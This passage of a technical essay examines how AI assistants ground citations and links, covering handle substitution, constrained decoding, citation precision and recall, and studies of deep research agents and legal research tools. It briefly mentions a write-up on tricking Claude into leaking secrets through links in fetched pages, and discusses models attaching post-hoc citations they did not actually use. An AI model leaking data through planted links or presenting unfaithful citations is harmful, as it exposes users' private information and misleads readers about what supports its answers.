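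The only evidence for a link inside a retrieved page is that the page's author once put it there. The link may be stale, and its text may misdescribe its target. Products differ on whether an assistant may follow such links. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic stopped Claude's chat version from opening links found in fetched pages, while Managed Agents may still open them, according to the October release notes.

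Matching an address against tool results is most misleading when the address comes from another model's summary. If one model searches the web and passes a summary containing an address to the model that writes the answer, the address will match a tool result even if the searching model miscopied it. The runtime can check whether the address came from the search by comparing it with the original results, if it has kept them.

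Summaries of long conversations raise the same problem. Since September 2026, developers using Anthropic's API have been able to replace earlier messages with a signed summary of them. The signature can show that nobody has altered the summary since it was signed, but not that every address in it was copied correctly.

Whether a value from an earlier session can be trusted depends on how it was stored. If the runtime saved page number 48213 with the call that returned it and the time, its origin is sound. A note the model wrote to itself is no more reliable than a summary. In both cases, the status `published` may be out of date, because someone could have deleted the page since. In Managed Agents, an agent can't fetch an address just because it read it in a saved file, so it has to find the address again with a search or get it from the user.

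A search snippet, the short extract shown under a search result, supports a claim only if it contains that claim, and even then the context may be missing. A snippet with the words "the barrage will power 150,000 homes" could come from a paragraph about an abandoned plan. A search also returns many addresses that don't belong in the answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports that, in traces of real use, assistants cited between 1.7% and 34% of the addresses their searches returned, depending on the platform. An origin rule permits all the returned addresses, so it doesn't help the model choose the right one.

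### Truth, accuracy and confidence

A reference can pass on all four questions while the claim it supports is false, because a grounded answer repeats its source's errors. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a user who asked Claude about a size limit in the workplace chat program Slack. Claude repeatedly answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, and linked to what appeared to be the correct page of Slack's documentation, but the page itself gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude was probably reading an old copy of the page that the fetch tool had stored, in which case it reported its source correctly.

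A model can be accurate without grounding, as when it recalls country capitals from memory, and a grounded assistant with a bad database can be wrong most of the time. *Cited but Not Verified* reports "factual accuracy", but its test checks whether the cited page supports the claim, so a claim that repeats the page's mistake passes and a true claim that the page doesn't contain fails. Alfaqeeh and colleagues distinguish grounding from accuracy. Their checker shows that a number matches an experiment's recorded results, not that the experiment was sound.

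Confidence is how probable the model rates its answer, or how sure the answer sounds. A model can give the recalled Wikipedia address a probability close to 1 even when no artefact supports it. A value copied exactly from a search result may still deserve little confidence.

*LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether assistants notice weak sources. It gives an assistant search results that show their origin and which other results they cite, and asks how well established the answer is. A judge records whether the assistant presented the answer as established fact, added a caveat, pointed out that it rests on one unverified source or on sources that cite each other, or did not commit to it. If five web pages repeat a figure from the same anonymous post, an assistant can accurately cite any of them, but the figure still has only one source.

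## Letting the model choose a reference and the system write it

An origin rule lets the runtime reject bad references, but the model still has to copy the good ones token by token. Handle substitution moves the copying to the runtime. The model writes a handle, which is a short label such as S3 that stands for a stored value, and the runtime replaces the handle with the value.

In the publishing example, the steps would be:

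1. The publishing call returns its result, and the runtime stores the page number under `P1.number` and the address under `P1.address`. It has already stored the six sources from the search as `S1` to `S6`, each with its title, author, date and address.
2. The runtime shows the model the results with their handles. It can leave out the addresses, because the model needs only the titles and the text to choose a source.
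3. The model writes a draft: "Your report is live as page `{{P1.number}}`, at `{{P1.address}}`. The cost estimate comes from `{{S3}}`."
4. The runtime searches the model's own words for anything shaped like a reference, such as a web address, a DOI or a five-digit page number. It deletes what it finds or sends the draft back for the model to correct.
5. The runtime looks up each handle and inserts the stored value. The user reads that the report is live as page 48213, at an address ending in `/r/48213-q7xm`.

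The search in step 4 has to come before the insertion, or the runtime would flag the values it had just inserted. The table shows what happens to four possible drafts.

| The model writes | The runtime | The user sees |
|---|---|---|
| `{{P1.address}}` | Inserts the stored address | The right link |
| An address ending in `/r/48231-q7xm` | Finds an address in the model's own words | No link, or a corrected draft |
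| `{{P2.address}}` | Finds no such handle | No link, or a corrected draft |
| `{{S4}}` instead of `{{S3}}` | Inserts source S4 | A real source, but the wrong one |

The runtime would also send back an address that the model had copied correctly. This rules out lucky matches, because the runtime writes every value itself, though it seems wasteful.

Substitution also prevents chimeric references if the runtime inserts the whole citation from one record. An example is the Self-Refine citation that attached an invented author list to a real identifier.

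### The guarantee and its conditions

Let $A$ be the set of stored values, $\sigma(h)$ the value stored under handle $h$, and $R(y)$ the set of references in the final answer $y$. If every reference in the answer came from substitution, then for each $r$ in $R(y)$ there is a handle $h$ with $r = \sigma(h)$. Since $\sigma(h)$ is always in $A$,

$$R(y) \subseteq A.$$

This holds for any model, however bad. The difficulty is in making the "if" true, which takes three conditions.

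The runtime has to detect every reference that the model writes itself. Web addresses and DOIs are easy to recognise, but BOND-1 could be a product name, 48213 could be a number of households, and a court decision such as *Leiske v. Kidd* is named with two surnames. A detector that flagged every number would stop the assistant from writing that a barrage powers 150,000 homes. The model can also extend a stored value, for example by writing `/edit` straight after `{{P1.address}}`, which produces an address that no system returned. The runtime can prevent this by inserting each address as a finished link that the surrounding text can't change.

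The model also must not spell out an address in words. A reader can follow "go to the company's site, then slash r, slash 48213", but a search for links won't find it.

The store must contain only what real systems returned. Otherwise, an address that the model invented and printed with a program would get a handle. Handles must also keep their values. If a second publication overwrote `P1`, an older draft that used `P1` would point to the new page.

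Even when all three conditions hold, the model may choose the wrong handle. The design of the handles affects how many of these mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose there are six sources, labelled S1 to S6, and the model writes a wrong digit from 1 to 9 at random. Five of the eight wrong digits belong to a real source, so most slips produce a wrong reference without an error. If the labels were random three-letter codes, only five of the 17,575 wrong codes would belong to a real source. But random codes don't help when the model misjudges which source it needs, and they are probably harder to copy.

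### SymGen

Programs have filled values into prepared sentences since at least the 1980s, but people had to write the sentences. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which a language model writes the sentences instead. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 data with named fields and asked for a text with `{{field}}` wherever a value belonged. In a basketball report, the model might write `{{visitor.city}}`, which ordinary software then replaces with "Portland".

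Three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 games from Rotowire, a collection of basketball statistics, to see how often the models chose the right field. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%. For comparison, the researchers searched the text for each value in the data and linked it to the field it came from. This method was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because small numbers such as 12 occur in many fields. The SymGen result is impressive, but the sample is small. Models may also choose less accurately among sources with labels such as S3, which don't describe their contents the way field names such as `visitor.city` do.

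Depending on the model and the task, up to 4% of the texts contained at least one reference that the software could not fill and printed as "undefined". Less often, a mistake in the template syntax made the whole text fail to render.

The method can also make answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers fell from 94% to 66% when it had to use fields and had no examples to follow. GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%, and current models would probably lose less.

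SymGen also allows calculations inside the braces, such as adding the scores of two quarters. Software then computes the result from stored values, using a formula that anyone can inspect. On a set of school mathematics problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75% with SymGen and 64% by reasoning in ordinary text. Many of the remaining errors with SymGen came from sensible but mistaken formulas.

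In another experiment, 60 people looked for errors in basketball reports. In some reports, the researchers had replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most two, the kind of mistake that substitution allows. For half of the reports, participants could point at a number to see which field it came from. This made them 20% faster and 5% more confident, but it didn't help them find more errors.

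### Quotations and citations filled in by software

The same idea works for whole passages. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a system built at Invetech, a medical device design company. Software divides the source documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each a unique reference string, such as the document's name and section. The model receives the chunks and their strings in its context, with instructions to quote whole chunks and put each chunk's string at the top of its quotation.

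After the model finishes, the software discards the text of its quotations and keeps only the strings. It looks up each string in the database and inserts the original passage, which the user sees on a blue background. If the string isn't in the database, the quotation is invalid. The strings have to be unique, which takes care when several documents have a "Section 1: Introduction" or the collection holds multiple versions of a document.

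Yeung compared this with an ordinary retrieval system on a private set of 60 questions. Every passage on a blue background was verbatim, as the method guarantees. The passage was relevant in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for the ordinary system. The share of answers with invented statements outside the passage fell from 12% to 2%, a difference of about six answers. Yeung calls the results preliminary.

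Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, also propose extracting text instead of rewriting it, for documents such as operating procedures and staff policies.

Anthropic added a similar feature, called Citations, to its programming interface in January 2025. Willison (2025) writes in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that it spares developers the difficult parts of Yeung's method. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits each document into sentences before the model reads it. The model writes its answer with pointers to the sentences it uses. Software then converts each pointer into a location and copies out the text there.

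Suppose the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks what colour the grass is. The answer "green" comes back with a citation to characters 0 to 20 of document 0 and the cited text, "The grass is green." Counting starts at zero and the end position is excluded, so the next sentence occupies characters 20 to 36. For PDFs, the location is a range of pages instead.

The May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Citations* said that "citations are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November edition describes the same process but omits that sentence. Either way, the guarantee covers only the citations that appear. The November edition shows how to extract a list of fields from a document with a citation for each. It advises developers to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because "The API doesn't guarantee either."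 It also says that a prompt asking only for JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. A developer who wants a source for every claim must therefore check separately for missing citations.

A related feature, described in Anthropic's *Search results*, supplies links. The developer passes in each search result with its title and its address or internal identifier, and each citation returns them exactly as given. If the developer's software supplied the wrong address, the citation will contain it too.

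One of Anthropic's examples also shows that such features leave much of an answer unprotected. The reply tells the user to run `pip install company-sdk` and cites the guide that contains this command. Software filled in the citation, but the model wrote the command, so it could have miscopied the package name and the citation would still have been valid.

There is little public evidence on how much Citations improves answers. In *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API*, Anthropic (2025) reports that the feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most systems that developers build themselves. One customer, the financial software company Endex, says that invented sources and formatting problems fell from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two kinds of error and comes from a customer's endorsement, but zero invented sources is what the design should produce. The figure does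 not show whether the cited passages support the sentences that cite them.

### Allowing only valid identifiers

A different method, called restricted or constrained decoding, lets the model write the identifier itself but removes every token that would lead to an invalid one. It usually relies on a prefix tree, which stores all the valid identifiers so that those with the same beginning share a branch.

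Suppose the company's website has only three pages, numbered 48213, 48217 and 48302, and each digit is one token. After 48, the tree allows 2 or 3. After 482, it allows only 1, and after 4821, it allows 3 or 7. At each step, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add to 1. The model therefore can't write 48231, even if it gives 3 a high probability after 482, but it can still write 48217, which is somebody else's report.

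da Silva, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, use this method to find related scientific papers. They trained a small language model to read a short description of one paper and write the beginning of a description of a related one. These beginnings, of at most 12 tokens each, serve as identifiers. There are 184,288 of them for 11,359 papers, stored in four prefix trees for problems, methods, results and contributions. Every completed identifier leads to a real paper, though not necessarily a related one. The researchers therefore compared the model's suggestions with a map of known relationships between the papers and dropped those it didn't support. This raised the share of related papers found in the first 20 results from 28.4% to 32.2%.

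GRAFT has to be retrained before it can return new papers, so this design is unsuitable for records that change quickly. Adding a new page number to a prefix tree is easy, but nothing leads the model to choose that number unless it is also in the model's context.

Package names suit restricted decoding better, because a registry publishes the full list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 706,618 names from PyPI, the main Python registry, and applies the restriction only when the model is writing a package name in an installation command. Without the restriction, 3% to 8% of the packages that five models recommended were invented. Showing the models some valid names first still left 3% to 6% invented. With the restriction, none of the five models invented any packages, but answers took 7% to 28% longer.

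The zero follows from the method, since the models could write only names on the list. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the models recommended the right packages. They found that scores on a standard programming test stayed the same, but the restriction applies only to installation commands, so those scores are weak evidence of how well the models chose packages.

A large prefix tree can be slow on the specialised chips that run language models. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) addresses this problem and also points out that the tree can leave out items that exist but are unwanted, such as old ones. In the same way, an assistant could exclude links it knows to be stale.

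As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) puts it, these guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". They also apply only to completed output, so if the answer reaches its maximum length in the middle of an identifier, the user gets a fragment.

### From an invented reference to a wrong one

Suppose a user asks for the number of a report that the company never published, so the correct answer is "none". The model gives a probability of 0.90 to various invented identifiers, 0.06 to the real report X, 0.03 to the real report Y and 0.01 to "none". The valid answers have a total probability of 0.10. If the software removes the inventions and divides each remaining probability by 0.10, the result is:

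| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifiers | 0.90 | 0 |
| X | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "None" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The chance of a correct reference has risen from 1% to 10%, but the chance of a real but wrong one has risen from 9% to 90%. Before, the user would usually have received a number that matched no report, which a simple lookup would reveal. Now the number usually opens a real report, but the wrong one, and someone has to read it to notice the mistake.

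If X had been the right answer, the same restriction would have raised the model's chance of giving it from 6% to 60%. Restriction therefore works well when the right answer is on the list and the model already ranks it above the other valid answers, for example when most of the answers the model invents are misspellings of the right one. It works badly when the right answer is missing from the list.

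*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reports a case in which a model called a library function with a setting that doesn't exist, `use_line_collection`. With restricted decoding, the model used settings that exist, but its answer was still wrong. A nonexistent setting usually causes an error when the program runs, but a real, unsuitable one may not.

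The same problem affects handles. Restricting the model to existing handles would remove most of SymGen's rendering errors, but the model may then choose an unsuitable source instead, without the word "undefined" to show that something went wrong.

Including "None" in the list doesn't solve the problem, because the model may give it very little probability. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested this with small models that had to choose one of ten tools or answer "None". In half of the 400 test items, the right tool was missing from the list. Restricting the output to the ten names and "None" lowered the smallest model's rate of correct refusals in English by 29.5 percentage points, compared with letting it write freely. About 6 of those points came from cutting the answer to one line.

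Lee tested three models in two languages. The restriction made refusals clearly less accurate in four of the six combinations and clearly more accurate in none. When the right tool was on the list, the restriction improved the choice in all six. The largest model's refusal accuracy fell by only 8.8 points in English and didn't clearly change in Korean. That model has 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, so leading models may do better.

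### One token at a time

The calculation above compares whole identifiers, but a prefix tree restricts the choice one token at a time, which can give a very different result. Suppose all the inventions begin with the same token as X, while Y and "none" begin with other tokens. That shared first token has a probability of $0.90 + 0.06 = 0.96$, and the tree allows it because X begins with it. At the next step, the tree removes all the inventions, leaving only X. The model therefore writes X with probability 0.96, not the 0.60 calculated above.

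| Answer | Whole identifiers | Token by token, inventions begin like X | Token by token, inventions begin like Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| "None" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the inventions begin like Y instead, Y gets 0.93, although the model originally gave it half the probability it gave X. In both cases "none" stays at 0.01, without even the small gain it had in the first calculation.

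In general, if $p(z)$ is the model's probability for a valid identifier $z$, renormalising over whole identifiers gives $p(z)/p(V)$, where $p(V)$ is the total probability of all valid answers. Token-by-token masking gives

$$q(z) = \frac{p(z)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to $z$. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call $\alpha_t$ the feasible mass. Whole-identifier renormalisation divides every answer by the same number, so their order stays the same. Masking divides each answer by a different number, so the order can change. When the inventions begin like X, the values for X are $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.06/0.96 = 0.0625$, which gives $0.06/0.0625 = 0.96$.

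*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that stocks soccer gloves and used soccer shoes, but no new soccer shoes. The model gives the used shoes a probability of 0.324 and the gloves only 0.06. With masking, it recommends the gloves 60% of the time, because "soccer" is the most likely first word and the gloves are the only stocked product whose name begins with it.

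*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that, to avoid this distortion, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid identifier. The runtime can calculate the probability of each handle and renormalise when there are six sources, but this takes too long with millions of identifiers.

Ye and colleagues correct the distortion by sampling. Their software generates an identifier with ordinary masking, accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the $\alpha_t$ from each step, and tries again if it is rejected. When the inventions begin like X, the software proposes X 96% of the time but accepts only 6.25% of those proposals, so each attempt has a 0.06 probability of producing an accepted X. It always accepts Y and "none", which therefore keep their probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. The accepted answers are then 60% X,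 30% Y and 10% "none", which are the right proportions. This takes ten attempts on average, because only a tenth of the original probability was on valid answers.

Correcting the distortion doesn't remove the original problem. The software now gives X 60% of the time instead of 96%, but X is still wrong.

### Abstaining when little probability is valid

A better remedy is to check how much probability the restriction removed. If the valid answers had a total probability of only 0.10 before the restriction, the runtime can leave the reference blank or have the model search again. The runtime can calculate this total directly for a short list, or estimate it for a long one from the share of attempts that Ye and colleagues' method accepts.

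Looking only at the first token isn't enough. In the example where the inventions begin like X, every likely first token is allowed, so the restriction seems to remove nothing until the second step.

A rule based on confidence must also use the probabilities from before the restriction. The model's original probability for X was 0.06, well below a threshold of 0.5, but renormalisation raises it to 0.60, which would pass.

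It's unclear how much probability must be on forbidden tokens before the system should abstain. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found no visible relation between the probability removed at the first token and the harm until that probability reached about 0.48, above which the harm rose steeply. This suggests abstaining when about half or more of the probability is on forbidden tokens, but Lee did not test such a rule, and the result comes from small models choosing tools.

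The valid total can also be low for harmless reasons. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that must answer an equation in a strict format beginning with a brace. The model is more likely to begin with words such as "The answer is", so the brace has a low probability even if the model can solve the equation. With the format enforced from the start, the model answered 27 instead of the correct 14. A runtime that abstained whenever the valid total was low would then reject answers because of their wording. It can reduce this problem by measuring the total only where an identifier should come next, for example after "The page number is".

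Reddy and colleagues' solution is to have the model write a free draft first, then produce the restricted answer with the draft in its context. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, this raised the share of correct and valid answers from 32.9% to 43.5%. They tested mathematics and logic, where the model can work out the answer in the draft. A draft can't supply a page number the model has never seen, and it may contain an invented one, so the runtime would still need to measure the valid total before accepting a reference.

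## Whether a real source supports the claim it is attached to

Handles and restricted decoding can make every reference in an answer real, but the model still determines which claim each reference is attached to. A source supports a claim if a careful reader would accept the claim based on the source alone. Researchers call this relation entailment. A page showing that one barrage will power 150,000 homes doesn't support the same claim about another barrage, however similar the wording.

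### Citation precision and recall

To measure support, a person or program splits the answer into claims, usually one per sentence, and drops those that need no source, such as introductions. The person or program then judges whether each remaining claim follows from its cited passages.

Human raters originally judged whether a source supported a claim, as in Attributable to Identified Sources, a framework that Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues from the same year, gave the task to a model trained to recognise entailment. ALCE used two measures that are still common. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations support, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support a claim.

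Let $P_i$ be the set of passages cited for claim $c_i$, and let $E(P, c)$ be 1 if the passages in $P$ together entail $c$, and 0 if they don't or if $P$ is empty. For $n$ claims,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(P_i, c_i), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{useful citations}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

A citation is useful if it meets two conditions. The cited passages must together entail the claim, and the citation must either entail the claim alone or be necessary for the other passages to entail it. The second condition excludes irrelevant sources added to a claim that is already well supported.

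Here is an answer with four claims and five citations:

| Claim | Cited sources | Contents of the sources | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The barrage will power 150,000 homes | A, B | A gives the figure; B covers another barrage | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It will open two years late | C, D | C gives the planned year, 2029; D gives the new one, 2031 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It will cost £2 billion | E | E gives that cost for an abandoned design | No | 0 of 1 |
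| Local fishing crews oppose it | None | – | No | – |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. C and D support the claim about the delay only when read together. A judge that compared the claim with one source at a time would reject it, and recall would fall to 25% and precision to 20%.

Other tests use looser rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, counts a citation towards precision if the cited passage supports some key points of the statement. Source E might pass under this rule, which would raise precision to 80% even though the answer gives the wrong cost.

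### Search assistants and deep research agents

Published estimates of how often cited sources support their claims vary widely. Rao and colleagues cite two other benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 difficult research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 test whose tasks come from real use of Perplexity, a search assistant, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

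*Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software extracted every claim and its citations from the models' reports and fetched the cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page supported the claim. Among the 11 commercial models, the share of citations judged to support their claims ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The method may be too strict in two ways. It compares a claim with one page at a time, so a claim that is supported only by several pages together can fail. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may include sentences the citation wasn't meant to cover.

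Citations seemed to support their claims less often when models searched more. The researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 78.6% with two calls to 45.9% with ten and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. More than 92% of links still worked at every setting. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more passages in its context is more likely to mix up which passage each fact came from.

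A drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The 78.6% could represent as few as 11 citations out of 14. In the main test, where the commercial models made at least 73 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score under any limit above two calls. The questions or instructions probably differed between the main test and the tests with call limits.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured recall in three open-source deep research systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. These figures are lower partly because recall counts claims with no citation, which a score for citations alone leaves out.

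The study also traced where the errors began. In each system, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents write notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the report. The study compared each agent's output with its own inputs, so mistakes an agent had inherited were not counted against it. Extracts from single pages were wrong in 3.8% of cases in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent. But AI-Q's research notes, which combine several pages, had a mistake in 70.8% of sampled sentences, counting missing citations as mistakes.

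In about 70% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, the information was in the orchestrator's input but its citation was missing or incomplete. Most of the other errors were invented content. MS-Agent sometimes cited one of its own internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model throughout, mostly invented content and often attached a precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Two systems with the same recall could therefore differ greatly in how often they mislead readers.

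### Errors by automatic judges

Most of these figures depend on a language model's judgement. If a judge accepts a supported claim with probability $a$ and an unsupported one with probability $b$, and the true share of supported claims is $s$, the measured share is

$$m = as + b(1-s).$$

If the judge accepts 80% of supported claims ($a = 0.8$) and 20% of unsupported ones ($b = 0.2$), a system whose claims were all supported would score 80%, and a true gap of 10 points between two systems would appear as 6. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, and its true share of supported claims would be about 46%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But if the judge wrongly rejected a fifth of the supported claims and never accepted an unsupported one, the true share would be about 60%.

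An error rate of a fifth is realistic for older judges. *Cited but Not Verified* reports that a specially trained GPT-3.5 scored about 80% on AttributionBench, a 2024 test of such judges. Hirsch and colleagues compared their newer judge, GPT-5 mini, with human annotators on 50 sentences. Given six labels to choose from, it picked the same one as the annotators 76% of the time, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Choosing among six labels is harder than answering yes or no, and the annotators disagreed with each other on some sentences.

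A judge can also make the same kind of mistake as the model it checks. It may accept a claim because the claim matches its training data, even though the cited page doesn't contain it.

Hirsch and colleagues test all the cited passages together. They label a claim "insufficient citations" when the inputs support it but the cited passages don't cover all of it. In the example above, citing only D for the delay would get this label. A joint test can be too lenient if the judge fills in a missing step. For example, one page may give a barrage's cost and another its output, but together they don't show that its electricity is the most expensive in Europe.

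### Retrieval and legal research tools

Retrieval often supplies a real passage that doesn't answer the question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system to answer questions from Wikipedia. Software cut the articles into passages of 100 tokens. For each question, a keyword search selected 30 passages, a second program reordered them by relevance, and the model received the top five. Cutting articles this way can separate a figure from the sentence that qualifies it, and the right passage may not reach the top five.

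Ranking by similarity works particularly badly in law, where the passage most like the question may come from the wrong state or from a decision that a higher court has overruled. The model may also repeat a general rule that was common in its training data instead of an exception in the retrieved text.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three tools that search professional legal databases: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers registered 202 questions before the test, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. A second person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade in 85% of cases.

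The grading separates whether an answer is correct from how well its citations support it. A correct answer is:

- grounded if its key claims cite valid, relevant authorities;
- misgrounded if it cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply;
- ungrounded if its key claims have no citation.

A citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is grounded if it is attached to the claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* for the same claim is misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or the answer was ungrounded.

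| Tool | Accurate and grounded | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Retrieval therefore helped, but part of the improvement came from giving fewer complete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucinated share is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

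These rates combine false statements with misused sources, so they don't show how often a real authority failed to support a claim, but the examples include serious failures of this kind. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court decided. In another answer, it presented a defendant's announcement as the court's view. Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

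The gap between the tools may be partly due to answer length. One false statement makes a whole answer count as hallucinated, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to match Westlaw's would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%.

### The vendors' replies and newer tests

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters replied that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that the researchers should have used Westlaw's tool. Stanford answered that the company had refused several requests for access to Westlaw's tool. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) prints both statements. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and Westlaw's tool had the highest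 hallucination rate of the three. The company responded that its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each result, showed about 90% accuracy (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024).

The choice of questions may explain some of the difference, since Thomson Reuters said its figure reflected how customers use the product. But the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, so those questions, which might seem unfair, don't explain the Stanford result.

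LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower rate and that Lexis+ AI "delivers hallucination-free linked legal citations". It meant that each linked citation leads to a real document, not that the document supports the claim. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would keep this promise. LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing, presenting it as a win over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* on its website.

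The results are now more than two years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the results predate LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. A newer comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 American legal questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the specialist tools 78% to 81%, but the specialist tools averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources.

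That comparison provides little evidence about the products in the Stanford study. All the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer. The score for sources also combines their relevance, strength and number, so it doesn't measure the rate of misgrounding.

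Court cases show that the problem persists, but they don't show how common it is. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

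Even a source that contains the claim may not justify using it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should also check whether the authority applies in the relevant place, at the relevant date and at that stage of the case. In mathematics, *Re2Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find a published theorem that would justify the next step of a research proof. The best model succeeded in 7.0% of 200 cases. Models much more often returned a theorem that its source contained, but often they hadn't established that its assumptions held in that proof. The models had to use a fixed search tool, so they might do better with their own browsing.

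### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. It is faithful if the source was also in the model's context and influenced what the model wrote. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It generates the answer without using the retrieved passages, then finds one that agrees and cites it. They call this process post-rationalisation, and the resulting citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model searches only for the word "Berlin", it may instead cite a passage about the city's nightlife, which doesn't support the claim.

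Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model Cohere trained to write cited answers, attaches citations by matching words. After the model answered a question with citations, they appended a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave no information about the answer, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage.

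When the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if that passage was a random one, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract overstates this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, because the figure applies only to passages that the researchers had altered. The passage that originally supported the answer was usually still available, so the model may have used it and then carelessly added a second citation. The experiment is good evidence of word matching in one 2024 model but weaker evidence that the model answered from memory.

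A correct but unfaithful citation works as well as a faithful one for a reader who opens the page today, but it can become wrong when the source changes. If the barrage's owner lowers the estimate from 150,000 homes to 120,000, a model that relies on the page will give the new figure, while one that relies on memorized data may still write 150,000 and cite the corrected page.

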